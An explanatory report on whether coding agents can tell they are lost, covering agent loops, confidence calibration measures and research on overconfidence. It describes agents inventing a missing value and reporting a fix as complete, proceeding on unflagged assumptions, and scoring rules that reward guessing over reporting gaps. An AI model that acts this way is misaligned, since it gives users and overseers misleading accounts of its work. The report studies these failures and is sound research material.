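# Whether coding agents can tell that they are lost

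## What it means for a coding agent to be lost

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop on a code repository (the folder of files that makes up a software project), reading and editing files, running commands and taking in the results. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions, limits and working context.

An agent is lost when it works from a wrong or incomplete picture of the task, the code or the environment, and its present course will not correct that picture. An agent that misspells a function name, runs the program and reads the error message is not lost, because it now has what it needs to fix the mistake. Whether an agent can tell that it is lost is a question about function and behaviour, meaning which signals arise in the system, what the agent reports and what it does next. Saying that an agent "notices" a gap means that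 some signal of the gap arises and can affect later steps, and implies nothing about experience.

### The loop and the context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that runs Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools, a few facts about the local machine and the user's request. The model then generates a response. If the response is a tool call, such as a command that lists a directory, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. That message, which may be a question or an announcement that the work is complete, ends the turn and returns control to the user. So the agent can stop and ask at any step, and nothing in the basic cycle checks the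 work before the agent declares it finished.

For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use this sequential think-act-observe loop as their main control structure. Eleven combine several kinds of loop, sometimes with a stage that runs tests and sends failures back for repair. The agents' tools differ less. Every agent that lets the model choose its actions can read, search, edit and execute code.

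At each step the model can use only the text in its context window, which has a fixed maximum size, and what it retained from training. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code's window holds the conversation, file contents, command outputs and standing instructions. The same page says that Claude "sees your whole project", and goes on to describe the agent's ability to search for files and open them. Until the agent does this for a given file, the file's contents don't affect its work unless the model knows them from training.

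An agent can also lose information when its context window runs short of space, because the harness compacts the conversation into a summary. Anthropic warns that this summary may drop detailed instructions from early in the session. The remaining context can also be inconsistent. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) describes search results that mix facts from before and after an edit in a single response. As a result, an agent may try to fix a broken function call that does not exist, or build a patch from facts that were never true together.

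Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, give the shortfall a formula. For an edit e, let C be the set of facts that must be right for the edit to be correct, R the facts present in the context at that moment, and K the facts the model holds from training. Then

D(e) = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

counts the required facts that neither source covers. They call this number coherence debt. A fact may arrive by either route, so an agent can write correct code for a popular library without opening its documentation and fail on an unfamiliar one that looks just as simple.

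### A bug fix with a missing value

In a hypothetical case, a company's invoicing program crashes when it exports certain old customer accounts, and a coding agent is assigned the bug report. The agent finds that the export function looks up a tax rate, which these accounts don't have. It reads the specification, which requires every invoice line to carry the customer's tax rate but doesn't cover accounts without one. The sample data in the test files uses 20% throughout. The agent adds a line that falls back to 20% and a test that checks for this fallback. All the tests pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the crash.

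In fact, the finance department keeps individual rates for the old accounts in a ledger outside the repository, so the program, which used to crash, now sends out wrong invoices.

That edit has a coherence debt of one, and the agent could not reduce it to zero by reading the repository. A gap that the agent cannot close alone is a blocker. The agent is lost because its new test rests on the same assumption as its code, so the test compares an invented 20% with an invented 20%. In *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, a thesis proposal on tool-using agents, Mao (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a confidently wrong action produces a misleading observation that can make the next step seem more certain. Mao adds that the agent receives no external signal until the task ends. That seems too strong for coding, since compilers and tests return results throughout, but a test that the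 agent wrote on a false premise will pass when the code shares that premise.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) offers a definition that shows how 20% can look satisfactory to the agent. Whether an implementation choice meets a requirement depends on the premises used to judge it. The fallback meets the specification exactly under the premise that accounts without a stored rate pay the standard one, but nothing in the task supports that premise. In "specification satisficing", an agent considers a choice that meets the requirement on the task's own terms, then accepts a lesser choice as good enough on premises of its own. In the paper's worked example, DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed. Before writing any code, it settled on a different approach to keep a certain error, a preference that the task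 does not state.

### Five things that come apart

Whether code is wrong depends only on the code and what the task requires, so the 20% fallback is wrong regardless of what happened inside the model when it wrote that line.

An agent is uncertain when the model's probabilities are spread over different things it might write next. Suppose someone reruns the agent ten times from the moment before the fallback. If it writes 20% in four runs, zero in three and an error message in the others, it is uncertain about the value, although the line of code from any single run shows no sign of this. If it writes 20% all ten times, it has no such uncertainty but is just as wrong. An uncertain agent could also be right by luck, if it were working for a company whose old accounts do pay 20%.

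Noticing requires a signal, beyond a spread of probabilities, that marks this particular spot as one where things do not fit. The signal might be a statement in the agent's reasoning that the specification gives no rate for these accounts. It might also be a pattern in the model's internal activations that never reaches the text, which makes noticing the hardest of the five to observe.

Saying so means telling a person about the gap, whether in a final message such as "I assumed 20%, please confirm" or in a question halfway through. Changing course means doing something the agent would not otherwise have done, such as looking for the missing rates, waiting for an answer, or leaving the old accounts out of the export.

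*AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates saying that one is lost from changing course. Agents in its category "asks and waits" do both. An agent that "proceeds with flagged assumptions" says so but carries on, as does one that asks a question while delivering the work that depends on the answer. An agent can also change course without saying so, by leaving out the part that depends on the missing fact. The invoice fix falls under "proceeds with unflagged assumptions". That label describes only outward behaviour, so it applies whether the agent noticed the gap and kept quiet or never noticed it.

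How often agents guess in such a position depends heavily on the model. In August 2026, Mohammadi and colleagues published a study using tasks in which each of eight pieces of code needed a random value stored in a separate file. They removed some or all of the values and kept the tests out of the agents' reach. With all eight values present, agents running Claude Opus, Fable, Sonnet and Haiku, and OpenAI's Codex, passed every test. With four missing they passed 50% to 53%, and with all eight missing they passed none, as expected when the values can't be guessed. In one trial the agent created all eight missing files with made-up contents and proceeded. When every value was missing, Opus in Claude Code reported the problem in all eight of its trials, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI reported it in none of its eight and confidently handed over wrong work each time. These samples are small.

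### Two deficits

An agent that cannot tell it is lost may lack a sense of confusion, be unable to recognise failure, or both. An agent that lacks a sense of confusion does not notice, unprompted, that something doesn't fit while it is working. An agent that cannot recognise failure misjudges the result even when it can see the evidence or is asked directly.

Whether an agent should recognise its failure depends on the evidence available to it. In the invoice case, the agent cannot know that 20% is wrong because it has no access to the ledger. But it can see that the specification omits the rate, and can correctly conclude that it cannot finish the task properly without a fact that nobody has supplied.

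| | Judges the result correctly on review | Misjudges the result on review |
|---|---|---|
| **A signal arises during the work** | While writing the fallback, the agent remarks that the specification gives no rate. On review it reports that 20% is a guess and the fix is incomplete. | The agent remarks that the rate is missing and fills in 20% for the time being. All tests pass, and on review it calls the fix correct. |
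| **No signal arises during the work** | The agent writes 20% as if it were given. Asked to check the patch against the specification, it finds that no rate is there and withdraws its claim. | The agent writes 20% as if it were given. Asked to check the patch, it rereads the specification, cites the passing tests and confirms the fix. |

The lower left cell is possible because a review gives the model a question and a particular line to examine, while nothing singled out that line during the edit. The upper right cell is possible because a signal at one line is a different judgement from a verdict on a whole patch. Passing tests can outweigh an early remark, and in a long session compaction may have removed the remark from the context before the review begins.

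Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe two cases that come close to these cells in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. In February 2026 they had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model had solved, or would solve, a given task. One patch was meant to make an identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. A reviewer told simply to judge the patch gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs saw that a later function would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. Both reviewers had access to the same code, so the model was able to recognise the failure but did not do so when simply asked to judge the patch.

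The other case concerns a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before any code existed, an assessor put the chance of success at 45% and named the main risk, that the agent would need to know an exact internal name without a reference to check. After seeing a plausible patch, an assessor put the chance at 82%, but that patch also failed. The case only loosely matches the upper right cell, because the early doubt came from a separate run and was a response to a request for an estimate. It does show a correct worry giving way to confidence once the code looked finished.

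The deficits may often occur together. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) concludes that agents build later work on mistakes they do not notice, and that they "barely tell right from wrong" when asked to review. A single outside message that the work was wrong recovered part of the loss, while a fresh start without that message did not. This suggests that the agents were held back more by not knowing the work was wrong than by being unable to fix it.

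### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990) drew a related distinction for people. *Metamemory*, their framework for how people judge and steer their own memory, divides thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow back, which starts, continues or ends an action. Monitoring and control are logically independent. For example, Nelson and Narens sketch a "spylike mechanism" that has full information about a system but no power over it.

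In these terms, both deficits are failures of monitoring. An agent that mentions the missing rate, doubts its own fix and submits it unchanged has adequate monitoring but poor control. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a better signal would help little if the agent does not act on the signals it already has.

People are not a reliable standard for self-monitoring. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, and they recalled 49% on the test. People's judgements of how hard something will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know an answer they can't recall also do not correlate highly with one another, so monitoring is less of a single ability than the word suggests. This is not evidence about language models, but it makes it less surprising that an agent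 might do well at one kind of self-assessment and badly at another. Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) later found that monitoring guides control and that control also feeds back into monitoring. The agent in the invoice case does something similar when it writes a test and then treats the pass as a reason for confidence.

Nelson and Narens also compared introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers took what the telescope showed as a true view of the sky, while a student of optics examines the telescope itself to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts. Nelson and Narens took the second approach to introspective reports, and an agent's statement that it is confident or confused should likewise be treated as data to explain.

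Systematic study of this question in language models began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. The paper distinguishes two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer already written is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it produces any answer, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly.

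For P(True), the researchers showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. Answers that the largest model gave more than a 50% chance of being true were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, for short programs as well as trivia. The probabilities matched actual success reasonably well only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, the probabilities tended to be near 50% whatever the answer. For P(IK), the researchers trained an extra output on the model. After training on trivia questions alone, it separated the trivia questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with a score of 0.864, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.687 on Python functions. Training on a wider mix that included such functions raised the Python score to 0.881. The models therefore had usable information about their own limits,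 but extracting it for a new kind of task took further training.

Two smaller findings bear on the invoice case. P(IK) rose when the researchers placed a relevant source document in the context, so the estimate depended partly on whether the needed information was present. When they replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model was biased against choosing it. An agent whose specification has no fallback value is in much the same position, because the correct response is that none of the candidate values has any support.

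These experiments used single questions and single functions, with no repository, tools or earlier steps that could have gone wrong. The experimenters also asked for every estimate or trained a component to produce it, so the results are evidence about recognising failure but don't show whether any signal arises unprompted in the middle of a task. Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to coding agents with P(IS), the probability "that I succeed", where success depends on a series of edits, commands and tests.

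## Three explanations of why agents carry on when lost

The agent in the invoice case wrote an invented tax rate into the program and reported success. Researchers offer three explanations for this kind of behaviour. Agents may have no usable estimate of their own success to report (missing estimate). The model's activations or written reasoning may contain signs of failure that do not affect its answer or next action (unused signal). Or the agent may not have seen the decisive fact, so only tests, the harness or a person can reveal the mistake (missing fact).

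This report groups the research under three explanations to make it easier to present. The researchers below did not propose them as rivals, and several report results that fit more than one. All three can also hold in a single run. For example, an agent might have no access to the ledger of tax rates, remark that the rate is missing, fill it in anyway, and then rate the finished patch at 85%.

### Missing estimate

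Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, conclude that agents are held back by a "lack of awareness of their own capabilities". They offered models coding jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. On this account, the agent's decision-making is sound, and a better estimate would lead it to turn down the hopeless jobs.

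Suppose an agent overestimates its chance of success by 30 percentage points. If success gains as much as failure loses, a job is worth taking when the chance of success is above 50%. The agent accepts a job with a true chance of 30% because it estimates the chance at 60%. It has no hidden doubt that better training in honesty could reveal.

A stronger version holds that the estimates do not differ between attempts that will succeed and attempts that will fail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) comes close to this view when it lists the lack of mechanisms for estimating what they don't know as one cause of models' overconfidence. But Barkan and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that most could tell the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't better than chance. If estimates are uniformly too high, a harness can require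 a higher estimate before it lets the agent proceed, but no threshold will separate good attempts from bad ones if both get the same estimates.

### Unused signal

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call it an "evidence-action gap" when an agent's effort and choice of next action stop matching what its tool feedback shows is still possible. They describe the gap as a side effect of training for completion, since an agent optimised to finish a task keeps trying to. In October 2026, they tested eight models on blocked repair tasks. In nearly every run that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to show this, but in a third of those runs it still used up its whole budget.

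However, evidence in the trajectory may not produce a signal in the model. Chen and colleagues use fixed rules to mark the step at which the tool output provides enough evidence, but an agent that still believed its next attempt would probably work would leave much the same trajectory. Showing that the agent had a signal but did not use it requires examining its reasoning or activations.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines activations in models answering ordinary questions rather than writing code. It describes hallucination, the confident production of false or unsupported content, as a failure "of control rather than of knowledge". Just before a model writes its first word, the researchers take its score for the most likely opening of an answer and subtract its score for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive result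 means the model is about to answer. In ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the components that favour answering act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the balance. The experiments don't show whether anything similar happens in a much larger model halfway through a code repair.

A signal can also affect what the model says without affecting what it does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models that were told the penalty for a wrong answer often gave informative confidence figures but mostly failed to use them to decide sensibly when to abstain. This seems to conflict with the finding of Barkan and colleagues that decisions follow stated estimates. The difference may come from the stakes. In the job experiment, any chance of success above 50% justified going ahead, whereas the penalties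 here went up to 100. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 100, a model should abstain whenever its confidence is below about 99%. A model might follow its estimates when the threshold is 50% and still not be cautious enough when it is 99%.

### Why pass-only scoring rewards guessing

If agents do ignore their own doubts, the way developers score them may be part of the reason. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns no marks. Their *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument.

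A benchmark that counts only passes gives one point for a patch that passes the tests, whether the agent guessed or had good reason for its answer. It gives zero for everything else, including a failed patch and an honest report that a requirement is missing. If an agent's best patch has a 1% chance of passing, submitting it scores 0.01 points on average, while stopping to report the problem scores zero. Submitting therefore scores higher on average whenever the patch has any chance of passing.

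Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader awards only zero or one and gives abstentions zero, abstaining is never among the test-taker's best responses, whatever the test-taker believes. The proof assumes a finite set of possible responses, at least one of which is correct. Some response must then have a chance of being right, so giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

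Suppose two agents face the same 100 tasks. Each can reliably solve 60 of them and has a 10% chance on each of the other 40. The first solves its 60 and reports that it can't complete the rest. The second submits a patch for every task and can expect 64 passes and 36 wrong patches. A leaderboard that ranks agents by pass rate puts the second ahead.

Real models show the same reversal. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. When the instructions said that only correct answers counted and abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini got more right, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy earlier had come from declining to guess.

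Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for expressing uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which asks for patches to real software issues and grades them with unit tests. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about coding benchmarks, where an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. The link can be more direct for coding agents because, as Chen and colleagues point out, developers also use passing tests as the reward in reinforcement learning.

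The proposed remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer and to state the penalty in the task. Submitting is then worth p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L).

Submitting raises the expected score when the agent's chance of being right is above 50% with L = 1, 75% with L = 3 and 90% with L = 9. At L = 1, the cautious agent in the example scores 60 and the guesser 28. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how such a change in scoring affects a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, which would discourage a developer from using it. With the scoring rule stated, it improved all four models' scores.

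The best reply is that a model may not be able to respond to the new incentives. In the same experiment, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by refusing every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also supports this reply. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. But if the missing-estimate explanation is right, models can't tell when they are uncertain.

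This reply is evidence against stating the penalty as a quick fix. It does not weaken the claim about what pass-only scoring rewards, because the four models had already been developed under the existing benchmarks. A fairer test is to train a model on a different reward. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for well-aimed questions during training, and both its questions and its pass rate improved.

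The exam analogy also fits coding agents imperfectly. A student who doubts an answer can only leave it or change it, while an agent can run a test and repair the patch. Pass-only scoring therefore rewards an agent for recognising a failure it still has time to fix, but not for reporting one it can't fix. If scoring is the main cause, agents should be good at catching mistakes they can repair and silent about the others. When no patch can pass, as in a repository the agent has no permission to edit, guessing and stopping both score zero. Any tendency to persist there must carry over from tasks where trying again improved the score.

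Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure an answer must be. Their 2025 preprint also doesn't cover errors that depend on unstated context, such as when someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Missing software requirements are often unstated context of this kind.

### Missing fact

Mohammadi and colleagues observe that an agent missing a fact does the work wrong instead of not doing it, because it has been asked to act. They recommend that harnesses keep the needed facts available and check them against what the agent produces rather than what it has read.

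The strongest argument for this explanation compares two hypothetical companies with identical repositories, specifications and tests. At one, old customers pay 20%, and at the other they pay individual rates listed in a ledger. An agent that never sees the ledger receives the same input at both companies, so its reasoning, activations and stated confidence will be the same apart from random variation. No one could tell from the agent's internals at which company its patch is wrong, and the same would be true of a more capable model.

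In the original case, the gap in the specification is at least visible. If the specification instead stated 20% for everyone but was out of date, a careful agent would have good reason to write 20%, and only the finance department or a test built from the ledger could catch the error. The explanation is most convincing in cases like this.

Trinh and colleagues also study withheld information, and they too note that agents can't reach knowledge that exists only in people's heads. But they identify judgement as the bottleneck. Their tasks contain gaps that an agent can discover as it works, and they expect the agent to recognise that more searching won't fill those gaps and to ask for the missing information.

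### What each explanation predicts

Taken strictly, the explanations lead to different expectations in four situations.

| Situation | Missing estimate | Unused signal | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone asks the agent for its probability of success** | The figure is too high. In the strong version it is also no lower for failures than for successes. | The figure is lower for failures but the agent acts as if it weren't, or the activations hold a better estimate than the figure. | The figure tracks success when the visible material settles the matter, and not when an unseen fact does. |
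| **Researchers read its activations** | They find nothing more accurate than the stated figure. | They find signs of failure even in runs where the agent reports success. | They may find a sign that something is missing, but none of whether the guess is right. |
| **It meets an error it cannot fix** | It expects the next attempt to work, and tries again. | Its reasoning or activations register the dead end, and it tries again. | It stops or reports the problem once the error messages have supplied the decisive fact. |
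| **A requirement is missing** | It fills the gap as confidently as if the task had given the value. | It registers the gap, fills it and does not say so. | It can report a visible gap, but not one that nothing hints at. |

Examining the model's activations should most clearly separate the missing-estimate explanation from the unused-signal explanation. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether an attempt will succeed. If the probe predicts success better than the agent does, that counts against the strong version of the missing-estimate explanation. The comparison should use successful and failed attempts at the same task, since a probe might otherwise learn only which tasks are hard. Even a good probe may read information that the model cannot use.

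A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence against an unused signal, because a better probe might find one. Stronger evidence would be agents stopping as soon as someone corrected their estimates. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, one outside message that the work was wrong recovered part of the loss. This is some evidence against an unused signal, although such a message may also work as an instruction to try something else.

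The explanation that agents carry on because they lack a fact is hardest to defend when they meet errors they cannot fix, because by then they have seen what they need to know. The persistence that Chen and colleagues found must therefore have another cause. An agent is sometimes right to retry, since some faults clear by themselves, but that can't justify dozens more steps after it has confirmed that only a person can help.

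A missing requirement explains why the agent gets the value wrong, but not why it doesn't report the gap. Opus and GPT-5 responded very differently to the same missing values, so something in the models or their harnesses must account for the silence. Mohammadi and colleagues did find that supplying the missing facts restored success, as the missing-fact explanation predicts.

The explanation may also vary between models. Trinh and colleagues found that agents sometimes held confident wrong beliefs without detecting a gap, which fits the "missing estimate" explanation. They also found errors that persisted after the agent had detected its uncertainty, which fits "unused signal". These patterns differed between the GPT, Gemini and Claude models they tested in April 2026, so a remedy that works for one family may do little for another.

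## How confidence in code is measured against correctness

The three explanations predict different relationships between an agent's confidence and its success. To test them, researchers need a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each attempt and a label of correct or incorrect. They can get each in several ways, and the choice of method can change the conclusion about a model.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

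A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and a researcher can combine these probabilities into a confidence score for a piece of code. Suppose the patch in the invoice case has 100 tokens, and the model gives 0.2 to the token that sets the tax rate and 0.99 to each of the others. The average is 0.98, so the one doubtful token barely affects it. The product is 0.07, but a product shrinks as code gets longer, whatever its quality. Taking the hundredth root of the product corrects for length, but the result is 0.97, which again barely reflects the doubtful token. Using the lowest probability, 0.2, as the score makes the doubt visible.

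Token probabilities mostly reflect how predictable text is, and buggy code can be very predictable. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a line of Python that GPT-3.5 completed with a known bug, at an average token probability of 91%. Across thousands of completed lines, those with an average above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time. Some companies also block access to their models' token probabilities.

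Researchers measure stated confidence by showing a model its own code and asking for the probability that it is correct. P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, is a variant. Spiess and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the two measures. Models also sometimes fail to give a number. When this happened in that study, the researchers asked again up to three times and recorded 50% if they still had no number, so some of the 50% scores don't reflect the model's doubt.

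Confidence can also be measured by how much several samples agree, which requires neither token probabilities nor asking the model. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had a model write one solution at its least random setting and five more at a more random one. If a token from the first solution also appeared in three of the other five, its confidence was 3/5. This method requires extra samples, and for a coding agent each one may be a complete run. It also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as using a 20% tax rate in all ten reruns of the invoice task.

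### Where the label comes from

Most studies of code label an attempt correct or incorrect by running tests the model never sees. The main alternative is to accept only an exact match with a reference solution, which is too strict for many purposes. When Spiess and colleagues applied both methods to GPT-3.5's line completions, about half of those that passed the tests differed from the original line.

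Tests can also be wrong. In the same comparison, 6.89% of the lines that matched the original exactly failed a test. The researchers traced this to flaky tests, whose results depend on conditions such as the network or the order in which the tests run. Faulty code can also pass if the tests are too weak to expose the bug. If a hidden test for the invoice program also assumed a 20% rate, it would label the bad patch correct. Code labeled correct may also lack something that matters to the user, such as security. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work scored general tasks or functional correctness, so code that worked but let an attacker in would have counted as a success.

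How well calibrated a model appears can depend heavily on how correctness is defined. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on repairing security flaws in real JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Its fixes matched the reference exactly 9.7% of the time, but an automatic code checker accepted 72.9% of them. A model that claimed 70% confidence in every fix would be almost perfectly calibrated if correct meant accepted by the checker, but far too confident if it meant an exact match.

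### The measures

Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of the attempts given confidence p are correct. A reliability diagram shows how close a model comes to this. Researchers sort attempts into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plot the share of correct attempts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. All points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated, and points fall below it where the model is overconfident.

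Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With N attempts sorted into bins S₁ to Sₘ,

ECE = Σ (|Sᵢ| / N) × |correct(Sᵢ) − conf(Sᵢ)|

where correct(Sᵢ) is the share of correct attempts in a bin and conf(Sᵢ) is its average confidence. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, and it depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Kaddour and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is the average confidence minus the base rate. That does show direction, but overconfidence on some attempts can cancel underconfidence on others.

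The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, but what counts as low depends on the base rate r. Someone who knows nothing about individual attempts and always gives r as the confidence scores r(1 − r). That is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, and only 0.09 when nine in ten do. The skill score measures the improvement over this uninformed strategy:

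Skill = (r(1 − r) − Brier) / (r(1 − r))

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, one that always gives the base rate scores 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative score. Spiess and colleagues cite the German weather service, which treats a score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

AUROC measures discrimination:

AUROC = P(p_success > p_failure) + ½ P(p_success = p_failure)

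where p_success and p_failure are the confidences of a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model could give figures between 0.98 and 0.99 for everything and still have a perfect AUROC. A high value may also reflect nothing more than an ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. None of these measures grades the questions an agent asks, for which HIL-BENCH has a separate score called Ask-F1.

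### Ten patches

Suppose an agent writes ten patches. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and two of those pass the hidden tests. It gives the other five 0.7, and one passes. The average confidence is 0.8 and the base rate is 0.3, so overconfidence is 0.50. Each group's confidence exceeds its success rate by 0.5, so ECE is also 0.50.

In the Brier score, the two successes at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the three failures at 0.9 contribute 0.81 each. The success at 0.7 contributes 0.09, and the four failures at 0.7 contribute 0.49 each. The total is 4.5, or 0.45 per patch. Giving every patch a confidence of 0.3 would score 0.21.

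AUROC compares each success with each failure, so three successes and seven failures make 21 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 8 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62.

Now someone replaces every 0.9 with 0.4 and every 0.7 with 0.2, the actual success rates of the two groups.

| | Original figures (0.9 and 0.7) | Remapped figures (0.4 and 0.2) | Always 0.3 |
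|---|---|---|---|
| **Overconfidence** | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **ECE** | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| **Skill score** | −1.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Remapping the confidence scores eliminates the calibration error but does not improve the agent's ability to tell good patches from bad ones. A developer who has time to review only the five patches with the lowest confidence would pick the same five before and after remapping.

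The remapping still helps in deciding whether to use a patch at all. At Barkan and colleagues' one-dollar stakes, an agent acting on the original figures would take all ten jobs and lose four dollars, while an agent acting on the remapped figures would turn them all down. But neither set of figures would help much in finding a patch worth using among the ten.

### Platt scaling

Researchers usually rescale confidence with Platt scaling, which passes each figure c through an S-shaped curve:

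rescaled confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(wc + b))

The values of w and b are fitted to a set of attempts whose outcomes are already known. For the ten patches, w is about 4.9 and b about −4.8, which lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.4 and one of 0.7 to 0.2. A curve with positive w always rises, so it keeps the attempts in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged.

If the original confidence figures are unrelated to success, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and gives every attempt a confidence close to the base rate. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". ECE then drops close to zero, as in the last column of the table, and a careless reader may mistake a useless figure for a well-calibrated one. A reader can detect this from the skill score, which is also close to zero.

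The perfect ECE in the example also overstates how well the curve works, because the curve was tested on the same ten patches it was fitted to. Studies avoid this by fitting the curve to some attempts and scoring it on others. In the experiments of Spiess and colleagues, rescaling could need more than 64 labelled examples to produce a positive skill score and a lower ECE, and the results kept improving with hundreds of examples.

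Judged by ECE alone, Platt scaling can work very well. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished patches, ECE fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when they instead told the reviewer to look for bugs. A team that only wants its average forecast to be right may do better by fitting Platt scaling to a few hundred past results than by improving its prompt.

### Completion, synthesis and repair in 2024

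Spiess and colleagues carried out the early systematic study of calibration in code generation. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Codex (an early code model, unrelated to today's coding agent) and CodeGen2-16B, all from 2023 or before. The models did three kinds of work:

- **Line completion:** filling in a missing line in 1,988 functions from 50 popular Python projects.
- **Function synthesis:** writing short functions from descriptions, using 164 problems from HumanEval and 880 from MBPP.
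- **Program repair:** fixing single-line bugs, 120 with tests and 3,000 scored by exact match.

For each output, researchers computed the average and the product of the token probabilities, asked the model to give its confidence as a percentage, and asked it whether the code was correct. As a check, they also used the length of the code as a measure of confidence.

Before rescaling, almost no confidence measure beat the base rate, and the best skill score was about 0.05. Confidence was too low in some cases and too high in others. GPT-3.5 passed the tests on 72% of the MBPP problems, but the product of its token probabilities was close to zero, which gave an ECE of 0.71. On the smaller repair set it passed 19%, while its average token probability was above 90%, for an ECE of 0.73. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence as a percentage, the AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across the five datasets,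 which is close to guessing.

Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of that improvement was bucket collapse. Skill scores reached 0.15 on function synthesis and 0.09 on line completion, and never exceeded 0.05 on repair. As in the ten-patch example, scaling reduced ECE for GPT-3.5's true-or-false answers on HumanEval from 0.37 to 0.11, while AUROC stayed at 0.73.

The choice of correctness label also made a large difference for line completion. The rescaled product of token probabilities had a skill score of 0.38 to 0.43 at predicting whether a line would exactly match the original, but only 0.07 to 0.09 at predicting whether the tests would pass.

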